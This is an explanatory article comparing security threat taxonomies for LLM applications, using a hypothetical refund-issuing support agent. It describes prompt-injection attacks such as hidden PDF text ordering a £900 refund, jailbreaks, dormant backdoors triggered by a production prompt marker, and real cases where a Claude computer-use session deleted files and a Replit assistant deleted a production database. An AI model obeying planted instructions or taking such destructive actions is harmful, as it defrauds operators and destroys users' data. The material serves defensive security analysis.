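# Layered threat taxonomies for LLM application security and the place of model alignment

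## The parts of an LLM application and the basic security terms

A threat taxonomy for applications built on large language models (LLMs) classifies the ways people can attack such an application and the ways it can fail on its own. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks. An LLM application is a larger piece of software that combines an LLM with prompts, data sources, memory, tools and ordinary code. Layered taxonomies divide the application into parts with their own owners, defences or limits of trust, and sort threats by part. The model's developer has trained it to follow intended instructions, refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. The model is the hardest part to place because this alignment training can serve as a defence, become a target, or go wrong and cause harm with no attacker present.

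The company that runs the application is often not the one that trained the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company designing a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model.

### A customer-support assistant

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances runs such an assistant. It reads customers' tickets and attachments, searches company documents, keeps notes from one session to the next, and can issue refunds. The assistant counts as an agent because the model chooses actions and carries them out over several steps by calling tools.

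A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked base, attaches the receipt as a PDF, and asks for a £45 refund. The shop's code assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will process. The context starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions written by the shop's developers, which tell the model to be polite, follow the returns policy, and never refund more than the customer paid. The code then adds a note from the application's memory that this customer had a toaster replaced in March, followed by the ticket and the text of the PDF. It also searches the company's files for the page of the returns policy on damaged goods and pastes that in. This step is called retrieval, and engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets the shop change its policy without retraining the model.

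The model then generates a tool call, which is text in a structured format that names the refund function, the order number and the amount. The model cannot move money itself, so ordinary code passes the request to the payment system and adds the result to the context. The model then writes a reply to the customer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop for LLM agents in general, in which code acts on the model's output and feeds the result back as new input.

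Finally, the code saves a note about the kettle to memory and writes the episode to a log. Choosing what to log is a security decision. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, so failed calls may be the first sign of one.

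The sources of the model's context differ in who can write to them:

| Source of text | Who can influence it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developers |
| Ticket and attachments | Any customer, and anyone whose document a customer forwards |
| Company documents | Staff, and outside suppliers of files such as product manuals |
| Memory | The assistant's earlier output, which earlier tickets helped to shape |
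| Tool results | The payment system, and anyone who can fill in a text field that it returns |

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes any of this, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and joins them into one sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this sequence as a single stream that holds system instructions, user queries, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Text tagged as system takes priority over text tagged as user, and the model should use tool results to inform its answer but not follow instructions in them.

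But models do not follow the tags reliably. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged. They add that the output alone does not show whether the model lost track of the tag or tracked it and gave it no weight.

The usual architecture does not separate instructions from data deeper in the model either. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and it places instructions and data in the same vector space, as *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out. The attention mechanism, which determines how much each token affects the processing of the others, also does not distinguish instructions from data, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

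Engineers have fixed this problem before. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the values that users supply, so the database engine can never interpret a value as a command.

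David C argues that LLMs have no counterpart to that remedy and may never get one, because a model only predicts the next token. On this view, comparing the problem to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. Part of the difficulty is that a ticket sent to the support assistant is both data and a request that the shop wants the model to act on. A strict rule to ignore every instruction outside the system prompt would block legitimate refunds along with the attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, still treats the weakness as an architectural problem that a better system prompt cannot fix.

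### How developers train the model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions or requests, so if given a complaint about a kettle, it might write a second complaint instead of a reply.

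Instruction tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with ideal answers. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is often easier than writing an answer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the LLM so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. It adjusts the LLM directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the LLM from drifting too far from it.

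These steps change how probable various outputs are rather than writing rules into the model, so a refusal is a tendency, sometimes a very strong one. Further training can weaken it. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can target instruction tuning and RLHF to restore capabilities the developer had curbed, and that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many applications built on it.

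"Alignment" has two senses in this field. In the narrow sense, common in security writing, an aligned model refuses harmful requests and resists manipulation. Vassilev and colleagues use this sense when they list RLHF "for safety alignment" and the system prompt as technical restrictions that an attacker may try to get around. In the broad sense, an aligned model acts as people intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms", and add that these people may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

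A model can be aligned in one sense and misaligned in the other. For example, feedback from satisfied customers might teach the shop's assistant to be so generous that it refunds kettles long after the returns period has ended. The assistant would then be misaligned in the broad sense, even if it refused every harmful request and nobody had attacked it. A taxonomy of attacks can leave this failure out. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

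### Threats, controls and trust boundaries

NIST's glossary defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or individuals through an information system, and a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a source of threat could exploit or trigger. The word "trigger" is useful for LLMs because it includes accidents. If the shop's refund tool accepts any amount, a fraudster can exploit that weakness, but a model can also trigger it without an attacker by misplacing a decimal point.

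A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack or failure. NIST's narrower definition of *security control* ties the term to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats those three aims as insufficient for LLM systems and adds others, including safety, accountability and "agency control", which means that the model cannot exceed the user's intent, its tools' privileges or the organisation's policy.

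A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line drawn through a program that untrusted data may cross only after validation. The entry defines a trust boundary violation as mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure or message. By that definition, the support assistant commits a violation every time its code assembles a context.

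The usual remedy, checking the input with code, also fails at this point. Code can verify that an order number has eight digits, but it can't verify that a paragraph of English contains nothing the model will act on. David C warns against filtering for known phrases because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. Checking is easier at the boundary between the model and the refund tool, where the data has a fixed form and ordinary code can compare the refund amount with the order.

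In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, published by the security firm NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) observed that a model can appear in a threat model as an asset, a control or a threat actor. In the shop, the assistant's model is an asset if its prompt or its access is worth stealing, and it becomes a threat actor if a hostile attachment steers it. A second model that screens incoming tickets is a control. nccdavid therefore recommended that designers give a model no access they would deny an attacker. A shop that followed this advice strictly could hardly let its assistant issue refunds.

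Most designers settle for defence in depth, which means using several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The Center for Internet Security's *Defense-in-Depth* describes it as layered mechanisms with redundancy in case one fails. AI developers also combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). For the shop, defence in depth might mean a model trained to ignore instructions in attachments, code that caps each refund at the purchase price, and a member of staff who approves large refunds. The benefit depends on the controls failing for different reasons. A trick that works on the main model may also work on a screening model, but it will not change a refund cap enforced in ordinary code.

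### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input that makes a model depart from the application's intended instructions. Suppose the PDF receipt contains white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to refund £900 to a card number in the text. The model processes this text with the rest of the receipt and may produce the tool call. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in a document. It can also arrive in a web page or tool result. The customer may not know about the hidden text, for example if a dishonest seller produced the receipt. In direct prompt injection, the person using the assistant types the instruction.

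A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output its alignment training should prevent. For example, a customer might ask the assistant for a story in which a chemist explains, with quantities, how to make a poisonous gas from household cleaners. If the model supplies a working recipe, the jailbreak has succeeded without any use of the refund tool.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, as Willison (2024) complained in a blog post. The terms also overlap, partly because "jailbreak" refers to the attacker's goal and "injection" to the method. In Natanzi and Tang's account, jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection, which also covers data theft and the misuse of tools.

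The distinction matters most for the choice of defence. Refusal training helps little against the hidden text in the receipt, because a refund is not a harmful request and the assistant issues refunds routinely. This refund is wrong because of who asked for it, and the single stream of tokens does not preserve that information. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Limits on the refund tool reduce the damage from a confused deputy but do nothing about the poison recipe.

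### What a threat taxonomy is for

One purpose of a taxonomy is to give people a shared set of names. Vassilev and colleagues present theirs as a common language for later standards and practice guides. Even the oldest security terms need a common language, since NIST's glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of "vulnerability", including "the inability to withstand adversity".

A taxonomy also helps people decide where to put controls, which may not be clear from a threat's name alone. Natanzi and Tang use the example of "poisoning", which means planting harmful material in data that a system relies on. An attacker might poison the pretraining data, the alignment examples, the company documents or the assistant's memory. The shop can inspect its documents and the assistant's memory, but only the model's developer can do much about the training data.

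The third use is as a checklist. A team can go through a list such as the ten LLM risks published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, or a scheme that divides the application into named layers, and check which entries have no control against them. Natanzi and Tang offer their own table of lifecycle stages for this purpose. A full checklist shows that each entry has some control, but not that the controls work. A single attack can also fall under several entries, so a team that counts by category would record it several times. In an example from Natanzi and Tang, one attack arrives in a poisoned document, uses unusual characters to avoid detection, leaks the system prompt and calls a tool that has too many privileges.

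## Risk lists and attack catalogues: OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST and Cisco

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is the best-known checklist of this kind. OWASP (2026) released the third version on 3 August 2026. OWASP's publications have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat its lists as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), which sells software for testing AI agents.

OWASP sorts threats by risk, but it uses the word "risk" loosely, so its ten entries overlap. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a flaw in the application's design, misinformation is a kind of bad output, and the supply chain is a set of places where an attacker can interfere.

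| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data in an unauthorised channel, including logs and tool calls |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised or mislabelled models, training data and software |
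| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Harmful material planted wherever the system takes in or reuses data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that is credible enough for a person or program to act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as "system prompt leakage") | Extraction of the system prompt, tool descriptions or other text not meant for users |
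| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for the model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Model output that another component uses without checking it |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a search system computes for a passage so that it can find other passages with a similar meaning. The shop's assistant might use embeddings to find the right page of the returns policy. If the shop shared its search database with another company and their documents weren't properly separated, a search could leak one company's documents to the other's customers, even without an injected instruction.

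Only the top two entries kept their 2025 positions. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes the rise to the spread of agents, since most LLM applications were chat interfaces or simple single-step tools when OWASP first drew up the list. Improper output handling had the largest drop, from fifth to tenth, but a lower rank doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk. OWASP widened this entry, which now includes programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, and the security firm Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that an attacker can use them to steal data.

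The reshuffle also renumbered the entries. In a 2025 test report, LLM06 means excessive agency, but in the 2026 list it means unbounded consumption. Respan recommends recording the edition with every finding.

In some cases, the right entry depends on what went wrong. If the customer's browser runs a script in the assistant's reply, the risk is improper output handling, because the shop's code should have cleaned the reply. If the reply gives the wrong deadline for returning a kettle, the risk is misinformation.

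### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026 the project's leaders also gathered reports of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that they then built classifiers, programs that assign each report to a category. The classifiers could sort 6,639 incidents, and the other 1,075, about one in seven, had too little detail.

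Incidents make up a quarter of the ranking and votes three quarters, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They say a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the votes and the incidents differ widely.

If OWASP had simply averaged ranks, a 25% weight on incidents could have displaced the winner of the vote. A risk that came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and lose to a risk that came second on both, which would score 2. Prompt injection won the vote and finished first overall, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti reports that votes and incidents fully agreed on it. OWASP therefore probably used more detailed data than ranks, such as each risk's share of the vote.

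The votes and the incidents differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incidents, and finished seventh. Voters may have ranked it low because they work in security and think first of attackers, whereas a model can mislead someone without an attacker. Advait Patel, another of ReversingLabs' interviewees, says votes reflect what practitioners worry about and work on, while incidents reflect what has already caused harm. Both the votes and the incidents supported a higher rank for excessive agency.

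### Why recorded incidents include so few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the gap to what the project's leaders call a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (OWASP's report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

The explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if injection seldom caused harm and practitioners overrated it. The number of attempts that defences blocked, or the rate of incidents at companies with weak defences, would be better evidence. A high rate of injections at those companies would support OWASP, while a low rate would suggest that voters overrated injection. A collection of public incidents contains neither figure.

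OWASP's argument would also raise the rank of any other risk that teams defend against well. Web developers have been cleaning untrusted output for decades, so improper output handling might have its own defence effect, yet it finished last. Commercial interests could inflate the votes too. Constantin (2026) points out in The Next Web that Wilson, who co-led the project, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. This is a reason to treat the votes with caution, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

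OWASP's separate report on agents, from June 2026, gives the voters only limited support. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the report links injection to six of the ten categories on OWASP's list for agents, and injection connects most of the incidents. The link to six categories shows how many kinds of failure injection can lead to, but not how often it does so. Several of the cases the article describes began in other ways. In March 2026 an automated attack bot stole a publishing token and uploaded two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package used by dozens of agent frameworks. People downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in three hours. Another package, postmark-mcp, gained trust through fifteen clean versions before a new one added a line of code that sent data out. In 2025 a coding assistant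 at Replit deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

Differences in counting may also explain part of the gap. Injection is usually one step in an attack, and a public report may describe mainly the resulting damage. If hidden text in a receipt produced a fraudulent refund, one analyst might record a prompt injection and another excessive agency. A method that gives each incident a single category would therefore leave some injections uncounted. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a public dataset whose documentation shows no connection to OWASP's ranking, allows several OWASP labels for one incident. It also has an entry for each test in the vulnerability scanner garak, so its total mixes standard tests with real breaches.

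On this evidence, prompt injection's first-place ranking seems to reflect a judgement about exposure, because almost every LLM application reads text that someone else can write. The incidents do not show that injection causes the most harm today, and the defence effect remains an untested explanation. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, any defence effect probably comes mostly from controls outside the model.

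### Models as components and as actors

Consistent with that, OWASP mainly advises developers to assume that someone will eventually bypass the model's instruction boundary, the line between text the model should obey and text it should only use as information. Developers should then limit what the model can do and where its output can go. In the shop, ordinary code would hold the payment credentials and enforce the refund cap.

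This advice holds whichever ranking is right, because the cap limits the loss whether an attacker or the model's own mistake causes it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, who also spoke to ReversingLabs, adds that developers can make permissions deterministic even though the model is not.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, fears that companies will respond by adding ever more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve all of an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on each run, and he would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and correcting them. That is a good objection to rules that try to anticipate everything an agent might do. It is a weaker objection to a refund cap, which works without predicting the model's behaviour, and quick detection may come too late once £900 has left the shop's account.

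OWASP has also divided its guidance between two lists. The LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP published in December 2025, treats it as an actor that can call tools, carry memory between sessions and set off consequences elsewhere. Its entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, are:

| Number | Risk for agents |
|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack |
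| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of people's trust in agents |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents |

The support assistant has tools and memory, so it counts as an actor under OWASP's test. But the two lists overlap. Excessive agency is third on the component list, although it matters mainly when a model can act. OWASP therefore adds cross-references and advises teams to use both lists.

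### MITRE ATLAS: tactics and techniques

ATLAS is a knowledge base of threats from MITRE, the American non-profit behind the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses. It groups threats by their role in an attack and does not rank them. It follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems.

The top level of MITRE ATLAS consists of tactics, the attacker's aims at successive stages. Its July 2026 data file defines reconnaissance, for example, as gathering information to use later, and resource development as trying to establish resources to support the operation. The last stage is impact, the harm itself. Under each tactic are techniques, the methods attackers use to achieve it, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Analysts can therefore describe a whole attack as a path through the tactics. ATLAS also has case studies of attacks and a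 list of mitigations.

One case study closely resembles the shop's problem. In October 2024, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a PDF and asked Claude to work with the file through its computer-use tool, which lets the model operate a computer. Claude ran a command that deleted the user's files. PromptRiskDB, a copy of ATLAS data, labels the case an exercise because no criminal was involved.

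MITRE separates tests from real attacks for techniques as well. In autumn 2025 it added a maturity field, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if attackers have used it. PromptRiskDB lists prompt injection as "realized". This rating shows that injection is a problem outside the laboratory, but it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed, so it cannot settle the argument over OWASP's ranking.

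The autumn 2025 ATLAS data contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies. By February 2026 there were 84 techniques in 16 tactics, and 42 case studies, according to the explainer *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, so these totals are already out of date. Part of the growth reflects MITRE's work with banks, software companies and others to document threats to agents, so a new entry does not necessarily mean that attackers have invented something new.

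### NIST AI 100-2: the attacker's goals and means

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by five attributes: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. The system is either predictive, such as one that recognises road signs, or generative, such as an LLM.

The attributes distinguish attacks that might share a name. Someone who plants false examples in training data must control that data before the developer trains the model, while someone who hides text in a receipt needs only a document that the finished application will read. The two attacks could have the same goal, but they differ in stage and access.

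For generative systems, the index of attacks groups entries by the attacker's goal. An availability violation disrupts the service, an integrity violation makes it produce wrong results, and a privacy compromise exposes information. In a misuse violation, the attacker gets around restrictions on what the model may produce. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which are grouped by route rather than by goal.

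One attack can appear under several headings. Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) comes under availability, integrity and privacy. Direct prompt injection also comes under misuse, presumably because the person typing the prompt is often the one who wants the forbidden output. The March 2025 edition is still NIST's final version, although NIST plans to correct a reported error on the page where the index begins in a later revision.

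### Cisco's framework: security and safety together

The network equipment maker Cisco published a broader scheme in December 2025. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) cover both attacks on AI systems and harmful content. They argue that attackers combine the two, for example by using a single prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal training data.

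The security part of the taxonomy has four levels: 19 objectives (the attacker's goals), 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques and, at the lowest level, procedures. Procedures are the exact instructions and tools for an attack. Chang and colleagues do not count them because they are too numerous and change too quickly. The first objective, OB-001, is goal hijacking, and direct prompt injection is one of its four techniques. A separate part of the taxonomy lists 25 categories of harmful content.

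Cisco's scheme places each technique under one objective, whereas NIST lists an attack under every goal it can serve. This gives a team one place to look for each technique, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often supports several objectives. A count of incidents by objective would therefore depend on which objective Cisco had chosen for each technique.

Chang and colleagues define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values, but their safety categories cover only harmful content. The deletion of Replit's database does not fit well in either their security or their safety categories, because there was no attacker and the harm was not in the text. On OWASP's list it is a clear case of excessive agency.

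Chang and colleagues also compare the frameworks on seven points and give Cisco's a "Yes" on all of them. They give ATLAS a "No" for multiple agents and tools, which seems too harsh because MITRE had added techniques aimed at agents in September 2025.

### One hidden instruction under four frameworks

Suppose the white text in the PDF receipt succeeds: a dishonest seller wrote it, an unsuspecting customer attached it to a ticket, and the assistant sends £900 to the seller's card. The frameworks classify this event as follows:

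| Framework | Label | Use to a defender | What the label omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | LLM01 prompt injection and LLM03 excessive agency; also ASI01 agent goal hijack | Points to the refund tool's permissions as well as the hidden text | The order of events, and who could have planted the text |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Links the event to known cases, mitigations and later steps in an attack | Whether the assistant should have had the power to refund £900 |
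| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), an integrity violation after deployment | Shows that the attacker needed control of a document but no access to the model | How the application turned the model's text into a payment |
| Cisco | Goal hijacking (OB-001) through indirect prompt injection | Gives testers an attacker's goal to try against the assistant | Other goals that the same text could serve |

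OWASP's labels are the most useful for deciding what to change first. If the shop considered only LLM01, it might buy a better filter for attachments. LLM03 points to the refund tool, where a simple check could have stopped the payment even though the attacker had manipulated the model.

ATLAS is better suited to an investigation. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes injection as a possible first foothold for further steps by an attacker, so an investigator would then look for the tool call and any change to the assistant's memory. ATLAS's mitigations for prompt injection include logging the AI system's activity, which would give the investigator something to search. However, MITRE's links between attacks and defences are still incomplete. D3FEND, its separate catalogue of defensive techniques, matches attacks with defences through digital artefacts, which are the files and other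 objects that an attack touches. MITRE D3FEND's *Indirect*, the page for indirect prompt injection, has no artefacts defined yet.

NIST's classification is the most precise about the attacker. The seller did not need to have an account with the shop or know which model it used. Blocking suspicious customers is therefore a poor defence, because the customer did nothing wrong. The classification is less precise about the theft. Its index puts "compromising connected resources", the entry that seems to cover a hijacked refund tool, under privacy, although stealing £900 is not a breach of privacy.

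People applying Cisco's taxonomy could disagree about how to label this attack. Goal hijacking fits, because the text replaced the shop's goal with the seller's. But Cisco's fourth objective, communication compromise, includes attacks that inject messages across porous boundaries between components, which is also a fair description of the PDF.

A team that uses more than one framework has to translate between them. OWASP provides an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. According to Invicti, the NIST entries in the appendix are the AI Risk Management Framework and its companion profile for generative AI. Neither NIST AI 100-2 nor Cisco's framework is among the nine, so the shop's team would have to map those two itself. It would also have to work out which part of the application each label refers to, since only OWASP's excessive agency entry points directly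 to the refund tool.

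## Models that divide an application into layers

Like "poisoning", the label "adversarial inputs" covers attacks on different parts of an application. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives two examples. In one, the attacker slightly alters the numbers that represent an input inside the model, which calls for a defence in the model. In the other, the attacker writes a document that ends up in an agent's memory, which calls for a defence in the code that manages memory.

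Layered models sort threats by part of the system, but they divide the system in different ways. In one model, a new layer begins where the attack surface (the points at which an attacker can act on the system) changes. In another, it begins where responsibility passes to a different organisation. Others divide the application by function or lifecycle stage.

### Layers with separate attack surfaces

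Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM) has the most explicit rule for separating layers. Two attack surfaces belong to separate layers only if they have independent trust boundaries, so that a defender who watches one surface cannot detect an attack on the other without extra instruments. They must also need different defences, so that a control that works on one is "structurally inapplicable" to the other.

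Memory and tools pass the test because they need different defenses. The shop's assistant may search its memory by comparing embeddings, and an attacker can craft an entry whose embedding makes the search select it. A program that checks the format of tool results does not examine that embedding, and a check on embeddings does not stop a malicious tool result.

Chu divides an agent into seven layers this way:

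| Layer | Assumption an attacker exploits | Example of an attack | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation | The trained model is sound | Jailbreak | Training on known attacks |
| L2 Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning is true | A false premise that redirects its plan | Checking the plan before the agent acts |
| L3 Memory | Retrieved text is reliable | A false entry in memory | Recording where each entry came from |
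| L4 Tool execution | Tool results are facts | Indirect prompt injection | Minimal permissions for each tool |
| L5 Coordination | Other agents deserve trust because of their role | One hijacked agent passes a jailbreak to the rest | Using different models for different agents |
| L6 Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models are harmless | A malicious tool package | Verifying signatures and versions |
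| L7 Governance | Logs faithfully show what the agent intended | Harm that nobody can trace to a cause | Monitoring behaviour over time |

Only the first five layers form a stack inside the running agent. The ecosystem layer surrounds them because it covers components chosen before the agent started. The governance layer runs alongside all the others, and Chu compares it to the management plane of a computer network, which administrators use to observe and configure the rest. Governance counts as a layer under the test because an action log cannot block a jailbreak or a poisoned memory.

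The boundary between the foundation and cognitive layers is the hardest to draw, because both run on the same neural network. Chu separates them by what the attacker manipulates. At the foundation layer, an attacker might append a string of odd characters that a program has optimised to defeat the model's training. A tool that inspects the agent's plans would not detect that string. At the cognitive layer, an attacker might insert a plausible but false statement into the agent's reasoning, and training the model against odd strings would not help.

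This argument is convincing about the string itself but less so about its effects. If the string leads the agent to plan a £900 refund, the plan checker could still reject the plan. The test is whether a control can detect the attacker's input, but a shop may be satisfied with a control that catches the result.

### From immediate harm to dormant backdoors

Attacks on the same layer may also need different defences if one does its damage at once and another waits. Chu therefore adds four time classes, defined by the gap between the moment an attacker plants a payload, such as a hidden instruction, and the moment it causes harm. The fourth class has two forms. In the shop, the classes might look like this:

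| Class | Gap | Example | Where a defender could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Instantaneous | None: one call to the model | Hidden text in a receipt triggers a refund at once | The current input and output |
| T2 Session-persistent | Within one session | A false returns policy, planted early in a chat, decides a refund ten messages later | The whole conversation |
| T3 Cross-session cumulative | From one session to a later one | A false rule stays in memory for six weeks | Records of memory across sessions |
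| T4a Drift | No payload and no definite moment | Memory fills with unusual cases, and the assistant grows steadily more generous | Behaviour over hundreds of sessions |
| T4b Dormant | Until a trigger appears, which may never happen | A tampered model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears | The model's internals, with no guarantee |

The dormant form is a backdoor, a behaviour planted during training that appears only when a trigger is present. Chu imagines a financial-advice agent that a supplier has tampered with. The trigger is a marker that appears in the production system prompt but not in the test version. The agent gives sound advice throughout testing, then favours particular securities once real customers use it. No single recommendation is badly wrong, so the harm builds up only over thousands of conversations.

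An audit of memory would not reveal this backdoor because its payload is in the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and was never written to memory. T4b is therefore separate from T3, although both involve a long wait.

The fourth class is less coherent than the other three because it combines drift, which has no payload, with dormant backdoors, which do. Chu says that the two need different controls and that a team that confuses them will end up with controls that address neither. By that reasoning they should be two classes, and a security team using LASM would do well to record T4a and T4b separately.

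### When one OWASP label covers different defences

Chu claims that risk lists lead designers to put controls in the wrong place, because attacks with the same OWASP label can belong to different layers. Chu's evidence is a table of five documented attacks that compares the defence implied by each attack's label in OWASP's 2023 list with the defence implied by LASM.

Two attacks share the label "insecure plugin design" but fall in different layers. In the first, the malicious package postmark-mcp secretly added a blind-copy address to outgoing emails. Chu puts this attack in the ecosystem layer, where the remedy is to verify a tool against a recorded version before the agent loads it. In the second, text in a software project's files caused the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's commands. This attack belongs to the tool execution layer, where the remedy is to mark file contents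 as untrusted and run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. Verifying packages does not limit the damage from a command once the assistant has decided to run it.

Two other attacks share the label "prompt injection". In the first, a manipulated image jailbreaks one agent, which passes the jailbreak to other agents in ordinary messages. LASM puts this attack in the coordination layer and recommends authenticating messages and using different model families, since a payload that works on one family may fail on another. Authentication alone would not stop the attack, because the hijacked agent is a genuine member of the network. The second attack is an optimised string of the kind described above. LASM puts it in the foundation layer and recommends training the model against similar strings.

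The table's caption gives three attacks the prompt injection label, but the third, the poisoning of a document collection, has the label "training data poisoning" in its own row. So only two pairs support the claim. The optimised string is also an awkward example. According to the table, such strings read naturally enough to escape a filter for improbable text, but elsewhere Chu describes later attacks as an improvement because they read more naturally and escape such filters better.

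Newer OWASP lists have made part of the argument out of date. The ten risks of 2026 do not include "insecure plugin design", and the first pair would now probably be split, with the email package under supply chain and the coding assistant under prompt injection. But the second pair would stay together under OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection, and Chu is right that a designer cannot tell from this label whether to retrain a model or mix several of them. The comparison is still a little unfair because it compares LASM's detailed advice with what a designer might guess from a label. OWASP's entries also include advice, such as limiting what a model can do.

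### Layers with different owners

LASM shows where a control belongs in the system but not always who must build it. That question is pressing for applications that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to external tools and data, because several organisations may run parts of such an application. Plain-language descriptions of the tools also enter the model's context before any tool runs, so a hostile supplier can influence the model even if its tool is never called.

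Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, draw their boundaries by ownership. DPT stands for "defense-placement taxonomy", and each of its six layers has its own owner and its own means of control:

- The model provider trains the model and shapes how it chooses tools.
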